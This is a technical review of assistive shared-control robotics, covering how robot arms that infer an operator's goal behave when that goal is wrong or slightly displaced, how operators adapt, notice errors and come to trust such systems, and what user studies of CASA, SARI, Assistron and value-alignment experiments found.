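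suboptimality = cost so far + lowest possible cost from here to the goal − lowest possible cost from the start

It then calculates

confidence = tk / (2 × suboptimality)

operator's share = min(1, 1/confidence)

where t is the number of time steps so far and k is the number of dimensions in each command. The formula includes time because even someone heading for a listed goal strays a little more the longer they steer.

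After 10 steps with three-dimensional commands, tk is 30. If the suboptimality is 5, the confidence is 30/10 = 3. The operator's share of control is the inverse of the confidence, capped at 1, so the operator has one third of the control and the software has two thirds. If the suboptimality is 30, the confidence is 30/60 = 0.5 and its inverse is 2, so the cap gives the operator full control. In this example, the software assists only while the suboptimality is below 15.

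Zurek and colleagues also add a constant to the suboptimality, which lowers the confidence most during the first steps. Without the constant, an operator whose first step happened to lie exactly on the best path to a listed goal would immediately lose all control.

Eleven people, most with a technical background, tested CASA on a simulated arm that they moved with a keyboard. They reached for a goal on the software's list, reached for one that wasn't on it, and poured from a cup at a place the software didn't know. They did each task without help, with CASA, and with ordinary blending, where the share of control depended on the distance to the predicted goal. The researchers showed them the intended path beforehand and measured how far they strayed from it and how many keys they pressed.

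For the listed goal, CASA reduced effort (p < 0.0001) and error (p = 0.0013) compared with no help, and did about as well as blending. For the two unlisted tasks, it required less effort than blending (p = 0.0005) and produced less error (p = 0.005) because it gave control back to the operator. The results on those tasks were therefore essentially the same as with no help.

Each participant then demonstrated each of the unlisted tasks five times, and the software used inverse reinforcement learning to add them to its list. When people repeated the tasks, CASA reduced their effort compared with no help (p < 0.0001). It didn't make them more accurate at the simple reach, but it helped more with pouring, which was harder. Before the software learned the new tasks, it had prevented harm by returning control, but participants rated its help as useful only after it had learned them.

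An outcome measure can hide a wrong goal. In the pouring task, blending scored well on smoothness, but according to the paper it forced people to the wrong place, where they couldn't pour.

### Errors that pass the test

CASA should notice a spoon on the far side of the table. It is harder to notice that a target has been recorded slightly off its true position, because movements toward the true position also fit the recorded one.

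To get a rough estimate from the formula, suppose the recorded target is 40 cm away, the real one is slightly to one side of it, and the hand moves straight to the real one in 10 steps. The cost of each step is the hand's distance from the recorded target in centimetres, commands have three dimensions, and the added constant is zero.

| Distance between recorded and real target | Assistance share halfway there | Share on reaching the real target | Share after holding the hand there for 10 more steps |
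|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cm | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| 3 cm | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0 |

With a 3 cm error, the software's share of control falls to zero only if the operator keeps the hand at the real target for about seven steps. With a 1 cm error, the share never falls below a third, because each step at the real target adds 1 to the suboptimality while the amount allowed by the formula grows by 1.5. Keeping the hand there would also be difficult. By the earlier correction formula for blending, an operator facing a software share of 0.92 has to aim almost 12 cm past the real target, on the side opposite the software's goal.

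The centimetre scale is arbitrary but affects the result. If the cost were in metres, the software would tolerate even the 3 cm error indefinitely. A designer can make the test stricter by scaling up the costs, but it then gives more false alarms for people who steer badly. Zurek and colleagues acknowledge that a very unsteady operator heading for a listed goal might appear to be doing something new. That operator would then lose much-needed help.

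*SARI* (Jonnavittula, Mehta and Losey, 2022) found that CASA can also fail to detect a much larger difference between the operator's task and the tasks it has learned. Ten people used a real arm to drop a lemon into a pan, pour soup into it and stir it with a spatula. They first tried pouring when the software had learned only to drop the lemon, and first tried stirring when it had learned only dropping and pouring. The researchers capped the assistance share at 0.6 so that the operator could always steer. On both unfamiliar tasks, CASA's average share was close to that cap, and people took longer than without assistance (p < 0.001).

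This may be because the tasks overlap. Dropping a lemon and pouring soup both begin with picking something up and carrying it to the middle of the pan, so a program with only the first task on its list can account for much of the second. The developers of a rival method ran the comparison and also trained CASA's cost functions. Even so, it suggests that the success in simulation depended partly on how different the unlisted tasks were.

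The rival method, SARI, records people's movements and imitates them when the current movements are similar. Otherwise, it returns control to the person. On the two unfamiliar tasks, its assistance share was much lower than CASA's. Nine of the ten participants preferred it to both CASA and no help.

SARI can still be fooled by a near miss. To analyse its stability, Jonnavittula and colleagues use a simplified model in which the average assistance share falls along a bell curve as the distance δ between the learned and the wanted goal grows. In one dimension, it follows from their equations that the average pull toward the learned goal is proportional to

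δ × exp(−δ² / 2σ²)

where σ² combines the variance of the recorded demonstrations with that of the operator's commands. The pull is strongest when δ equals σ. If σ is 3 cm, an error of 1 cm produces about 52% of the maximum pull, 3 cm produces all of it, 6 cm produces 45% and 9 cm only 5%. In this model, a goal that is moderately wrong interferes most. A smaller error leaves little to disagree about, and a larger one makes the software let go. Nobody seems to have tested this prediction on people by varying the error in steps.

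### Learning a missing goal from repetition

In an earlier test of SARI, with ten other participants, the researchers showed how ordinary blending can fail when the software lacks the user's goal. The software's possible goals were a notepad and a roll of tape, but a user wanted to open a drawer next to the notepad. At first the help moved the arm in roughly the right direction. As the user turned toward the drawer, the software's confidence that the notepad was the goal increased. The arm got stuck between the user's commands and the software's, and the software never gave back control. The early help toward a nearly right goal made this conflict possible by bringing the arm close to the notepad.

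At first, SARI left the user in control during the drawer task and learned from the attempts. After six repetitions, people steered for a significantly smaller part of the task than they did without help (p < 0.001). For the notepad and the tape, which both programs could assist with from the start, SARI reduced effort about as much as blending did. Learning new tasks didn't make SARI worse at these two.

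However, when a simulated operator taught a real arm up to eight kitchen skills, SARI's performance declined as the number of skills grew. One reason the researchers give is that different skills pass through similar positions, where the software can't tell them apart. In a similar test with up to 20 simple reaching goals, accuracy stayed about the same.

The recordings that the software learns from can also be flawed. Dragan and Srinivasa (2012) warn in *Assistive Teleoperation* that strong help toward a wrong goal corrupts this data, because the recordings then include the operator's efforts to resist the arm. Jonnavittula and colleagues note that people may also stop steering and rely on SARI once they are confident in it. A program that learned from such runs would be imitating its own output, so the team suggests storing only runs in which the person made corrections.

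### Systems from 2026

Newer systems use general-purpose AI models to avoid relying on a fixed list of goals. In Fu and colleagues' system, a language model uses a description of the scene to repeatedly generate things the person might want to do, such as opening an oven. These become candidates in a particle filter, which weights each guess by how well it fits the evidence and replaces guesses as the situation changes.

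The method collects proposals until no more than 5% of them have come up only once, then discards those. This keeps the list short, but people with unusual goals, such as putting a sponge in the microwave, are the most likely to find theirs missing and may have to do the task without the robot's help.

Twelve people compared the particle-filter system with a plain joystick and two other recent systems, SAPS and CASPER. Eleven preferred the particle-filter system, and one preferred the joystick. When explaining their choices, users said that SAPS "often resisted their inputs". They had told SAPS their goal aloud, so the problem may have been how it moved rather than what it was trying to do. CASPER infers the goal and then carries out the whole action itself, and users said it "kept interrupting by predicting the wrong goal".

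The low assistance share of 0.1 probably contributed to that preference. People succeeded about as often and took about as long as with a plain joystick, but they spent less time steering. The systems differed both in how well they guessed the goal and in how gently they helped, so the study doesn't separate the two effects.

In *Assistron*, the machine does much more. An unmodified vision-language-action model (a general-purpose robot model) moves the arm by itself over long distances, and the operator takes over the fine steering when the gripper is about to grasp or release something. The experiments with misplaced guidance suggest that this is a sensible time to hand over control, since most of the harm in those experiments occurred when the tool was already touching the tube.

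Seventeen novices had up to seven minutes to rearrange a table to match a picture, which involved opening a drawer and putting four objects into containers. With voice commands alone, the model completed 13.7% of the work. With *Assistron*, people completed 91.3%, compared with 96.3% with a joystick. They took longer with *Assistron*, 324.5 seconds compared with 305.9, but were steering or speaking for only 56.5% of that time.

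People who were slow with the joystick saved the most time with help (a correlation of 0.76). This fits the earlier calculation, in which the same flawed help benefits an unsteady operator and harms a steady one.

Some of the conflicts came from a goal that was out of date or badly grounded. In one run, the model lost sight of the cup it was supposed to put a pen in and tried to drop the pen. Later, after opening the drawer, the arm stayed there until the user pulled it away, even though the user had asked for a grape. The paper warns that local steering like this can't reliably fix a serious misunderstanding of the instruction, and that the user's commands may conflict with the model if they differ from the movements it would normally produce.

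Within those limits, performance depends on how the person's and the model's commands are combined. *Assistron* treats the joystick command as a noisy measurement of the intended movement and uses it while the model is still generating its own movement. In a separate test with the drawer and grape, this produced shorter paths than averaging the two commands. The model can generate several quite different movements for one instruction, so averaging may combine the person's command with a movement that conflicts with it.

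Another approach is to learn how much help to give. BRACE, a system by Farhadi and colleagues, bases the assistance share on the probabilities of all the goals and on how tight the surroundings are. Suppose the best share is 0.8 if the person wants a cup and 0.2 if they want a block, and the loss is the square of the distance from the best share. If the probability is 0.6 for the cup and 0.4 for the block, acting as if the cup were certain means using a share of 0.8, which gives an expected loss of 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.144. A share of 0.56 reduces this to 0.086.

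BRACE also adjusts how it infers the goal based on how well the resulting help works. Farhadi and colleagues report that it improved success rate by 36.3% over unassisted control and by 6.3% over other recent methods. When the goal was highly uncertain, BRACE improved completion time by 23% over methods that first infer the goal and then decide on the help.

BRACE handles doubt about which listed goal is right, but it still divides the probability among a fixed set of goals. If the operator's goal is not in that set, BRACE can be as overconfident as ordinary blending.

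## How operators adapt, and whether they notice the error

Most systems that infer a goal from the operator's commands assume that people steer as they would without help. But when a wrong goal makes the robot arm drift right, the operator pushes left to correct it. The software then counts that push as evidence about the goal and changes its estimate.

### How a correction can mislead the software

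This can go wrong with the device that slides along a line. The operator wants it at 0, but the software has learned a goal 10 mm to the right. At an assistance share of 0.5, the operator can hold the device at 0 only by steering as if aiming 10 mm to the left. If the software updates its goal from those commands without accounting for its own assistance, it sets the goal to −10 mm. The operator then has to correct in the other direction, and the next update moves the goal back to +10 mm.

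Each update multiplies the error by −α / (1 − α), so the outcome depends on the assistance share:

| Assistance share α | Error at the start | After one update | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10 mm | −2.5 mm | 0.6 mm | −0.2 mm |
| 0.5 | 10 mm | −10 mm | 10 mm | −10 mm |
| 0.8 | 10 mm | −40 mm | 160 mm | −640 mm |

With a small share of control, the software finds the right goal despite its false assumption, but with a large share its learned goal moves further from the right one with each update, even though the operator corrects perfectly. Smaller updates help; at a share of 0.8, for example, the error shrinks if the software moves its goal less than 40% of the way to each new estimate. The software could also learn from the device's resting position, which is 0 if the operator corrects fully. But if the operator tolerates the drift at a share of 0.5, the device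 rests at 5 mm and the software learns that position instead.

Another option is to model how people respond to help. The controller in *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation* (2026) uses "level-k" models, which differ in how many steps ahead a person reasons about a partner's response. It estimates the operator's behaviour during the task and chooses its assistance based on that estimate.

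### Popping bubbles with different amounts of help

Aronson and Short (2024), in *Intentional User Adaptation to Shared Control Assistance*, tested whether people steer the same way with and without help. Twenty-four people, mostly students, used arrow keys to move a spiked ball around a screen and pop drifting bubbles. The ball could cross the window in about two-thirds of a second, which made it hard to control. Each person played three one-minute games, in varying order, with assistance shares of 0, 0.5 and 1. At a share of 1, key presses affected the ball only through the software's estimate of which bubble the player wanted.

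Players popped more bubbles with each increase in the share (p < 10⁻¹² for every comparison). They also described different ways of playing:

| What players described (out of 24) | Share 0 | Share 0.5 | Share 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actively controlling the ball | 15 | 10 | 4 |
| Aiming at clusters of bubbles | 7 | 11 | 0 |
| Steering in a general direction | 3 | 10 | 5 |
| Following the robot | 2 | 7 | 18 |
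| Pressing keys at random | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Pressing very little | 0 | 2 | 8 |

Players can invent explanations afterwards, so Aronson and Short also checked their key presses. The total change in steering direction differed between every pair of conditions (p < 0.02), in line with what players had described. Players who had half the control left the fine aiming to the software. When they had no control, many gave up on aiming, and one said they "devolved to mashing the arrow keys and it got everything".

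Random pressing did no harm in this game because any bubble would do. But the software still treated each press as a sign of which bubble the player wanted. If an operator developed the same habit when choosing between a cup and a spoon, the robot arm could go to the wrong one.

### Assistance toward goals nobody wanted

In a second experiment, Aronson and Short gave the software the wrong goals on purpose. Thirty passers-by, mostly students, used a joystick to position a robot arm above one of two cups of sweets and then lower the gripper. The software's three goals were arbitrary points in a triangle around the cups, so its help pulled the gripper away from both.

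In their first four attempts, at an assistance share of 0.5, people grasped a cup 42 times out of 120 (35%). The researchers then adjusted the difficulty to each person's results:

| Successes in the first four attempts | People | Share in the next four | Arm speed | Successes in the next four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 16 | 0.2 | Half | 61 of 64 |
| 2 | 9 | 0.5 | Unchanged | 16 of 36 |
| 3 or 4 | 5 | 0.8 | 1.5 times as fast | 10 of 20 |

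Everyone succeeded at least once. The people who had struggled most became almost perfect when the share fell and the arm slowed down, though the experiment can't separate the effects of those two changes. It also had no unassisted condition, so it doesn't show how much the wrong goals hurt performance.

People improved with practice. Across both sets combined, they averaged 0.3 more successes in the last two attempts of each set than in the first two (p < 0.03). Some of that improvement may have come from general practice with the arm. Several people said they looked for a place above a cup where the arm would hover, then lowered the gripper from there. Aronson and Short's mathematical analysis showed that this is possible anywhere inside the triangle of goals.

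At least one participant began by moving the joystick around to see how the arm responded. This is a sensible way to learn an unfamiliar machine, but software that treats every movement as a step toward a goal will make incorrect inferences from it.

### When the robot does something unexpected

Operators can plan around a machine's behaviour only if they can predict it. In *Imagining In-distribution States*, Sheidlower, Bethel and colleagues (2024) studied a robot that had learned by trial and error to carry a cup without spilling. Eighteen people watched it do this three times, then used it for a new task, watering five "flowers" with beads. The robot carried the cup along the flower bed while the person tilted its wrist to pour.

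The learned policy was wrong for this task because its training had penalised spills. When people tilted the cup, the robot entered situations that had never occurred when it carried the cup successfully, and it often veered away from the flower bed. Five of the 18 people worked out that they could wait until the cup was near the far end and pour as the robot moved back. Most of them needed almost the whole 60-second trial to find this out.

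The researchers tried two remedies. One stopped the robot's travel while beads were spilling. The other, IODA, detected when the robot was in an unfamiliar state and gave the policy the nearest familiar state instead, so the robot kept roughly to its usual path while the person poured. IODA matched people's expectations better than the unaltered policy (p < 0.001) and better than stopping (p = 0.006). It also distributed the beads better than either, though only slightly better than stopping (p = 0.020).

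The more closely the robot's behaviour matched someone's expectations, the better they tended to do. However, people rated the match after the attempt, when they already knew how well it had gone, which weakens this evidence. IODA works by hiding the spill from the policy, which would be a bad idea if the spill were an accident.

### Whether people notice small errors

Operators might not notice a pull of a few millimetres, though they would easily notice a robot veering away from the flowers. The most direct evidence on this comes from laboratory studies of reaching, in which researchers secretly change what people see or which movements count as successful.

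In *Awareness of Sensorimotor Adaptation to Visual Rotations of Different Size*, people adapted to a rotated view of their own movements. Those who weren't warned showed negligible awareness after rotations of 20° and 40° (0.02 on the study's index), and only a little after 60° (0.13). The study concludes that people usually don't notice a change made in small steps.

*Implicit reward-based motor learning* reports an experiment that shifted the zone in which a reach earned a reward. Everyone in the small-shift group began reaching toward the new zone, yet 60% of them said nothing had altered their feedback. In the large-shift group, 82% said something had.

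People counteracted the disturbance in the first study and followed it in the second, mostly without realising it. An operator who doesn't notice a wrong goal might therefore do either. They will probably steer against the drift if they can see the cup, but may come to adopt the machine's target if they learn only from the machine whether an attempt succeeded.

People also have to tell the machine's error from their own. Gaffin-Cahn, Hudson and Landy (2019), in *Did I do that?*, measured how large a shift has to be before people can tell the difference. As a rough illustration, an operator whose hand typically misses by 10 mm is unlikely to notice a constant 5 mm pull in one attempt. Over 16 attempts, the average of the operator's own misses typically shrinks to about 2.5 mm, and someone who kept track might notice the pull.

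Operators can also miss interference when the results are good. In *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action*, Wen, Yamashita and Asama (2015) asked people to use two keys to steer a dot into a square. People performed better and felt more in control when the computer ignored their mistaken key presses than when it carried out every press. *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* describes this help as unnoticed.

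That seems to conflict with the robot-arm experiments of Javdani and colleagues, in which help improved results but left people feeling less in control. The likely reason is that Wen's computer overrode only mistakes on the way to a goal it shared with the player, while the robot arm sometimes moved in ways its operators opposed. None of these laboratory tasks involved a learned goal. They show that people can miss small errors, but they don't measure how often operators of real robots do.

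### Telling the operator what the software has inferred

If operators can't tell which goal the software is helping them reach, a designer can show them. In *Aligning Learning with Communication in Shared Autonomy*, Hoegerman, Sagheb and colleagues (2024) tested a display of the robot's "belief", the probability it assigns to each possible goal.

In an online experiment, 25 people watched the start of an animated arm's movement and chose whether to steer it toward a green square or let it continue. In a laboratory, ten people guided a real arm to a green cube with a gamepad. Everyone did each version of the task with and without a display showing the robot's belief as percentages. With the display, online participants were more likely to let the robot continue, and laboratory participants gave less input (p < 0.005 for both).

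The paper concludes that people who can see the robot's belief intervene more when it is wrong and let go more when it is right, but the statistics it reports support only part of this. They compare total input and releases of control with and without the belief display, but don't separate right beliefs from wrong ones. Lower total input is consistent with people letting go when the robot is right, but it isn't evidence that they intervene more when it is wrong.

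Hoegerman and colleagues used this conclusion to change how the software interprets a push on the joystick. For each possible goal, it calculates

cost = change in distance to the goal + b × size of the push

The lower the cost, the more strongly the push counts as evidence for that goal. In the usual version b is always 1, while in the new one it is the probability displayed for that goal, on the reasoning that someone who can see that the robot has the right goal has little reason to push.

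Suppose the screen shows 90% for a cup and 10% for a spoon, and the operator makes a push of size 1 directly away from the cup and toward the spoon. The usual version gives costs of 2 for the cup and 0 for the spoon, while the new version gives 1.9 and −0.9. If evidence falls exponentially with cost, as in the paper, and the remaining constant is 1, the usual version lowers the cup's probability to 55% and the new one to 35%. The new version responds faster because the operator has pushed against a belief they could see.

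In a follow-up, 12 people did three kitchen tasks with the usual method, the usual method plus the display, and the new rule plus the display. They gave the least input with the last of these (p < 0.001 for each task), and rated it higher for control and for predicting their goals. But the new method also raised the share of assistance whenever the operator let go of the joystick, so the improvement may not come from the learning rule alone.

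*What Is My Robot Thinking?* tests the display more cleanly, because the software and blending stayed the same throughout. Twenty-five people used a robot arm to shelve groceries and sort recycling. They worked with either no information about the inferred goal or one of four displays. A screen or a voice gave either the most likely object alone or several candidates with their probabilities.

All four displays increased the proportion of time that the software guessed the right object (p < 0.05) and reduced how often its guess changed (p < 0.01). Since the software was identical, the improvement must have come from how people steered. They could see or hear a wrong guess and give clearer commands. The four displays didn't differ significantly, so showing extra probabilities had no measurable benefit. For shelving, 52% of participants preferred the screen with all the probabilities, but for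 the more cluttered recycling task, 48% preferred the one that highlighted a single object.

*Visualization of Intended Assistance for Acceptance of Shared Control* (2020) used augmented reality to show users a robot arm's planned path and goal. The users found the arm more predictable and were more willing to hand over control.

### Communicating through movement and resistance

A screen or headset adds equipment, and a screen also draws the operator's eyes away from the arm. *Legible Shared Autonomy* instead uses the arm's motion to show which object the software has inferred. When two objects lie in nearly the same direction, the most efficient paths to them look similar. The software therefore favors movements that would be likely if someone wanted the inferred object and unlikely if they wanted any other, so the arm may first swing slightly to one side.

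Twenty people tested the assistance on a screen with two targets close together. Halfway through each attempt, the researchers paused the task and asked which target the software had inferred. With ordinary assistance, people were right in 54 of 100 attempts, barely better than guessing. When the assistance moved in a way that made the inferred target moderately clearer, they were right in 96, and with a stronger version of that motion, they were right in 99. Some people found the stronger version too assertive.

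On a real arm, with boxes 8 cm apart, the clearer motion reduced the control effort of 15 people by 27% (p = 0.004). Each reach took 11.1 seconds instead of 9.9, because the arm no longer followed the shortest path.

These experiments didn't test what happens when the software is confident and wrong. The paper warns that clear, forceful motion could then make the wrong goal harder to ignore. The simulation's settings suggest that this risk is serious. The software's share of control rises to 0.8 when it is fully confident and close to its goal, and the person and the software have the same top speed. An operator pushing as hard as possible in the opposite direction would only slow the movement to 60% of top speed until the software changed its guess. The clearer motion warns the operator earlier, but under these settings they can do little about the error late in the reach.

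*Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* signals the inferred goal by making the arm easier to move in some directions than in others. While the software is unsure, the arm's resistance is proportional to

d₁ − d₂ × cos(angle between the operator's direction and the software's)

With d₁ = 2 and d₂ = 1, the resistance is 1 when the two directions agree, 2 when they are at right angles and 3 when they are opposite. When confidence passes a threshold, the software instead adds a spring-like pull that is strongest when the directions agree. An ordinary joystick can't push back, so its users notice the signal mainly in how readily the arm responds.

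Twelve people picked up one of three items with this system, with ordinary blending, and with no assistance. In some trials they kept the same target, in others a sound signaled them to switch partway, and in the most difficult trials they had to switch and then switch back. The researchers measured disagreement as 1 minus the average cosine of the angle between the person's and the software's commands. This measure is 0 when the commands point the same way and 2 when they are opposite.

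Ordinary blending didn't reduce disagreement compared with no assistance, and it did worse when people changed target and then changed back. The guidance field reduced disagreement compared with both. People also finished faster with it, and ten of the 12 participants preferred it. But the field also pushes the arm, so the study can't separate the benefit of the signal from the benefit of the extra help. Low disagreement isn't always good, because an operator who gives in to a wrong goal also agrees with the software.

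### The right object in the wrong place

Communicating the inferred goal seems to help when the software has picked the wrong object, although the best evidence comes from short tasks with a few distinct objects. No published study seems to show the same benefit for a target displaced by a small distance. *What Is My Robot Thinking?* leaves misaligned sensors to future work.

The same displays might not help. A screen that reads "cup, 99%" can be correct even when the arm is about to miss, and a box drawn around the cup in a camera image can fit perfectly while the arm's coordinates are wrong. The display might even do harm, since an operator who sees the right object identified may let go of the controls just before the part of the reach that needs correcting.

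Hoegerman and colleagues' learning rule could make this worse. In the example with the cup and the spoon, the operator might want the cup and push only to correct its recorded position. The software can't distinguish this from a push toward the spoon, so it still lowers the cup's probability from 90% to 35%. Because the screen had shown the cup, the rule gives the push more weight as evidence for the spoon.

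An overlay on the real table that marks exactly where the gripper will close could in principle reveal a small displacement of the learned goal. The overlay would have to be accurate to a few millimetres, and a calibration error that shifts the arm's goal could shift the overlay by the same amount and hide the displacement.

Touch may not solve the problem either. In *Embodied Supervision* (2024), people supervising another operator identified that operator's target more accurately when they felt the control commands (88%) than when they saw them (85%). But they were also choosing between whole targets, and in the tube experiment better force feedback didn't help people cope with displaced guidance.

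The software could treat a correction as information about how to do the task rather than which task the person wants. In Fu and colleagues' system, a language model writes a short program for each movement and revises it using records of how the person steered. Those records should be easier to interpret because the assistance has only a small share of control, so operators need only small corrections and their commands stay close to what they want.

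## What experiments show about trust in misaligned assistance

Studies often measure one of three things, operators' stated trust, their reliance on the robot, or whether that reliance is justified, and draw conclusions about another. Stated trust and reliance can differ. An operator can say they trust a robot arm and still grip the joystick tightly, or say they distrust it and let it steer because they are tired. Whether they should let it steer depends on how well the arm performs.

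### Trust, reliance and being right to rely

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on trust between people and in machines, defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that something will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could lose something. Reliance is behaviour, such as leaving the steering to the machine. Trust influences reliance, but so do workload, time pressure and people's confidence in their own skill. In one study it reviews, errors by a car navigation aid reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a city they knew than in an unfamiliar one.

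Whether an operator is right to rely on assistance depends on the results. Dragan and Srinivasa estimated that strong help saves time overall if the software picks the wrong object in fewer than 16% of cases. If only time matters, an operator is right to accept that help at an error rate of 10% and wrong to accept it at 25%, regardless of their questionnaire answers.

Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. Overtrust leads people to rely on a machine when they shouldn't, and distrust leads them to reject useful help. Lee and See also note that trust can be more or less specific to one function or one moment. This specificity matters when the learned goal is slightly wrong. If an arm moves well for most of a reach and then closes its fingers 3 cm to the side of the cup, the operator should trust it at the start but not at the end, and a single rating of the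 whole arm can't capture that difference.

Behavioural measures of trust also have problems. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, a 2025 experiment, measures reliance only as a choice between two extremes, in which people either let a robot deliver medicine by itself, with a 75% chance of success, or steered it themselves. For haptic guidance, *Selecting haptic guidance models in teleoperation* proposes checking whether the operator's hand moves in the direction of the guidance force, on the hypothesis that people who distrust the guidance will tend to move in another direction. This check could work when the guidance aims at the wrong object. But if the true target is 40 cm away and the guidance aims 3 cm to one side of it, the two directions differ by only about 4° at the start, so an operator who ignores the guidance completely would still seem to trust it.

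### A robot whose values differ from the person's

The most direct experiments on misaligned values and trust come from a group at the University of Michigan and its partners. Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024), in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, began with a simulation. A person searches a series of buildings for armed attackers, and at each one a robot recommends either going straight in or sending an armoured robot first. The armoured robot prevents injury but takes time. Person and robot each score the outcome as

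reward = −(health weight × health lost) − (time weight × time lost)

The two weights add up to 1, and the robot's weights can differ from the person's. The simulated person's trust is, on average, S / (S + F). S grows each time the robot's advice turns out well by the person's weights, and F grows each time it turns out badly.

A robot with the wrong weights lost the person's trust when attackers were common but kept most of it when they were rare. The rules of the simulation explain why. Suppose a cautious person has a health weight of 0.7, while the robot weights health and time equally. An injury and a delay each carry a penalty of 10 units before weighting. By the robot's weights, sending the armoured robot always incurs a penalty of 5, while going straight in incurs 5 only if there is an attacker. The robot recommends going straight in because the average penalty is lower. The cautious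 person finds this advice right when the building is empty and wrong when there is an attacker. The advice therefore looks right 70% of the time when 30% of buildings have attackers, and 30% of the time when 70% do, although the robot's values are equally wrong in both cases.

When the simulated person and the robot were both extremely cautious, trust was generally low even though their values matched. The robot recommended protection because of possible danger, but the person judged the advice by its outcome, and protection wasted time when the building turned out to be empty.

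The group then tested people in a video game with 40 buildings, 23 of which contained a threat. Each injury removed 5 health points, and deploying the armoured robot took about 15 seconds. Twenty-four students each played three missions, with a different version of the robot each time. One version kept its own weights and assumed the person shared them. Another used inverse reinforcement learning to estimate the person's weights from their choices, but applied them only to predict what the person would do. The third adopted the estimated weights as its own. *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Shi and colleagues, 2024) reports on the same 24 people and 30 others. For those 30, the learning started from typical values estimated from earlier participants.

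| Starting point and measure | Kept its own weights | Learned the person's but kept its own | Adopted the person's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical values: average trust (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Typical values: choices matching the advice (of 40) | 36.0 | 35.3 | 36.0 |
| Typical values: performance | 61.5 | 60.3 | 55.8 |
| No prior knowledge: average trust (0 to 1) | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| No prior knowledge: choices matching the advice (of 40) | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
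| No prior knowledge: performance | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

Performance combined the health and time left at the end, weighted by each participant's stated priorities. It didn't differ significantly between versions in either experiment.

Starting with value weights that roughly fitted most people was enough for people to trust the assistant, and adapting those weights to each person did not increase trust further. People said they would be less willing to rely on the version that adopted their weights than on the one that kept its own (p = 0.012). The researchers suspect this is because the changes made the assistant less predictable. When the assistant did not start with weights that fitted most people, adopting each person's weights raised trust by about half (p < 0.001 compared with the version that assumed the person shared its weights) and reduced the workload people reported.

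The number of times people's choices matched the robot's recommendations probably doesn't measure reliance. In the experiment without prior knowledge, average trust at the end of the mission with the robot that kept its own weights was only 0.33, yet students did what it recommended in about 28 of 40 buildings. Bhat and colleagues think people usually had enough information to decide for themselves and chose in much the same way in all three missions. If so, the robot that adopted their weights matched more of their choices because it had learned to recommend what they were going to do anyway. That would also explain why trust rose so much without a significant gain in performance.

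The finding that alignment matters most when risk is high comes only from the simulation, because the human experiments didn't compare high and low risk. Risk may also not be quite the right variable. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), 20 students used a general-purpose AI agent for several tasks. They trusted it significantly less after a moderate-stakes task in which it sent an email without showing it to them first than after a high-stakes task in which it picked out a file they could check (p = 0.005).

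In all Bhat and colleagues' studies, the robot advises and the person decides, so applying the results to shared control is an inference. Someone who disagrees with the advice presses the other key, and the robot's wrong values have no further effect on that choice. An operator sharing control of a robot arm has to keep working against the wrong goal. That effort could reduce trust in the arm more than bad advice would, but it could also make the error easier to notice, since the operator feels or sees its effects while steering. Bhat and colleagues name shared control as an area for future work.

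### When the machine's goal is the better one

Operators can also make bad choices, such as steering toward an unstable grasp or stacking a heavy object on a fragile one. Nikolaidis, Zhu and colleagues (*Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, 2017) built a robot arm that uses only its movements to try to steer the operator away from such a choice, and gives way if they insist.

The arm estimates which goal the person wants and how adaptable they are, meaning how likely they are to switch once they see where the arm is heading. In the experiment, the arm's program earned 11 points for reaching the better of two bottles and 10 for the other. It lost up to 0.32 points for every step in which the arm seemed to be heading for a different bottle from the person. Three steps of open disagreement therefore cancelled nearly all of the one-point gain, and a fourth turned it into a loss,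 so insisting on the better bottle was worthwhile only if the person was likely to switch soon.

Fifty-one people used a joystick to control a robot arm and clear two bottles from a table, three times each. Each person said which bottle they wanted to take first, and the researchers then made the other one the better goal. One group worked with an arm that always went to the better bottle, another with an arm that always helped with the person's choice, and the third with an arm that could do either.

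Of the 16 people who used the persuading arm, 9 were steering toward the arm's bottle by the last attempt, and 12 had done so at least once. Only 2 of the 17 people whose arm always followed their choice changed bottles. On a five-point scale, trust in the persuading arm averaged 3.94, which was higher than trust in the arm that ignored people's choice (p = 0.010). It was not significantly different from trust in the arm that always followed their choice, though with groups this small the study could have missed a moderate difference. The comparison with the arm that ignored people's choice isn't entirely fair, because the researchers warned the other two groups that the robot had "a mind of its own", and the paper mentions no such warning for this group.

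The experiment is encouraging if the machine really does know better, but most people went along with the arm even though nothing visible made one bottle better than the other. The researchers had assigned more points to whichever bottle the person hadn't picked. An arm with the wrong goal could run the same program, make the same movements and presumably persuade just as many people. The arm seems to have preserved trust by yielding to people who insisted, which a robot can do whether its goal is good or bad.

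### How trust falls and recovers

*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) reviews research finding that failures change trust more than successes do. Two experiments from 2025 show how trust usually changes after an obvious failure. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), trust in a robot that delivered building materials rose from 65.3 to 76.5 after a success, fell to 57.0 after a failure, and rose back to 65.6 when the robot apologised with a sad face. The apology recovered 44% of the lost trust in this task and 38% in a second one. *When Robots Say No* (2025) measured trust for longer after a robot let people down. By the end, trust had nearly returned to its earlier level among people who got an explanation (7.89), while it reached 6.21 among those who got none (p = 0.026).

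Neither experiment involved shared control, and each used a single, conspicuous event. A wrong learned goal is closer to what Lee and See call a chronic failure, one that lasts until someone repairs it. In the studies they review, trust kept declining under chronic failures until operators understood the fault and learned to work around it. A fault's predictability mattered as much as its size, and a small fault with unpredictable results hurt trust more than a large constant one.

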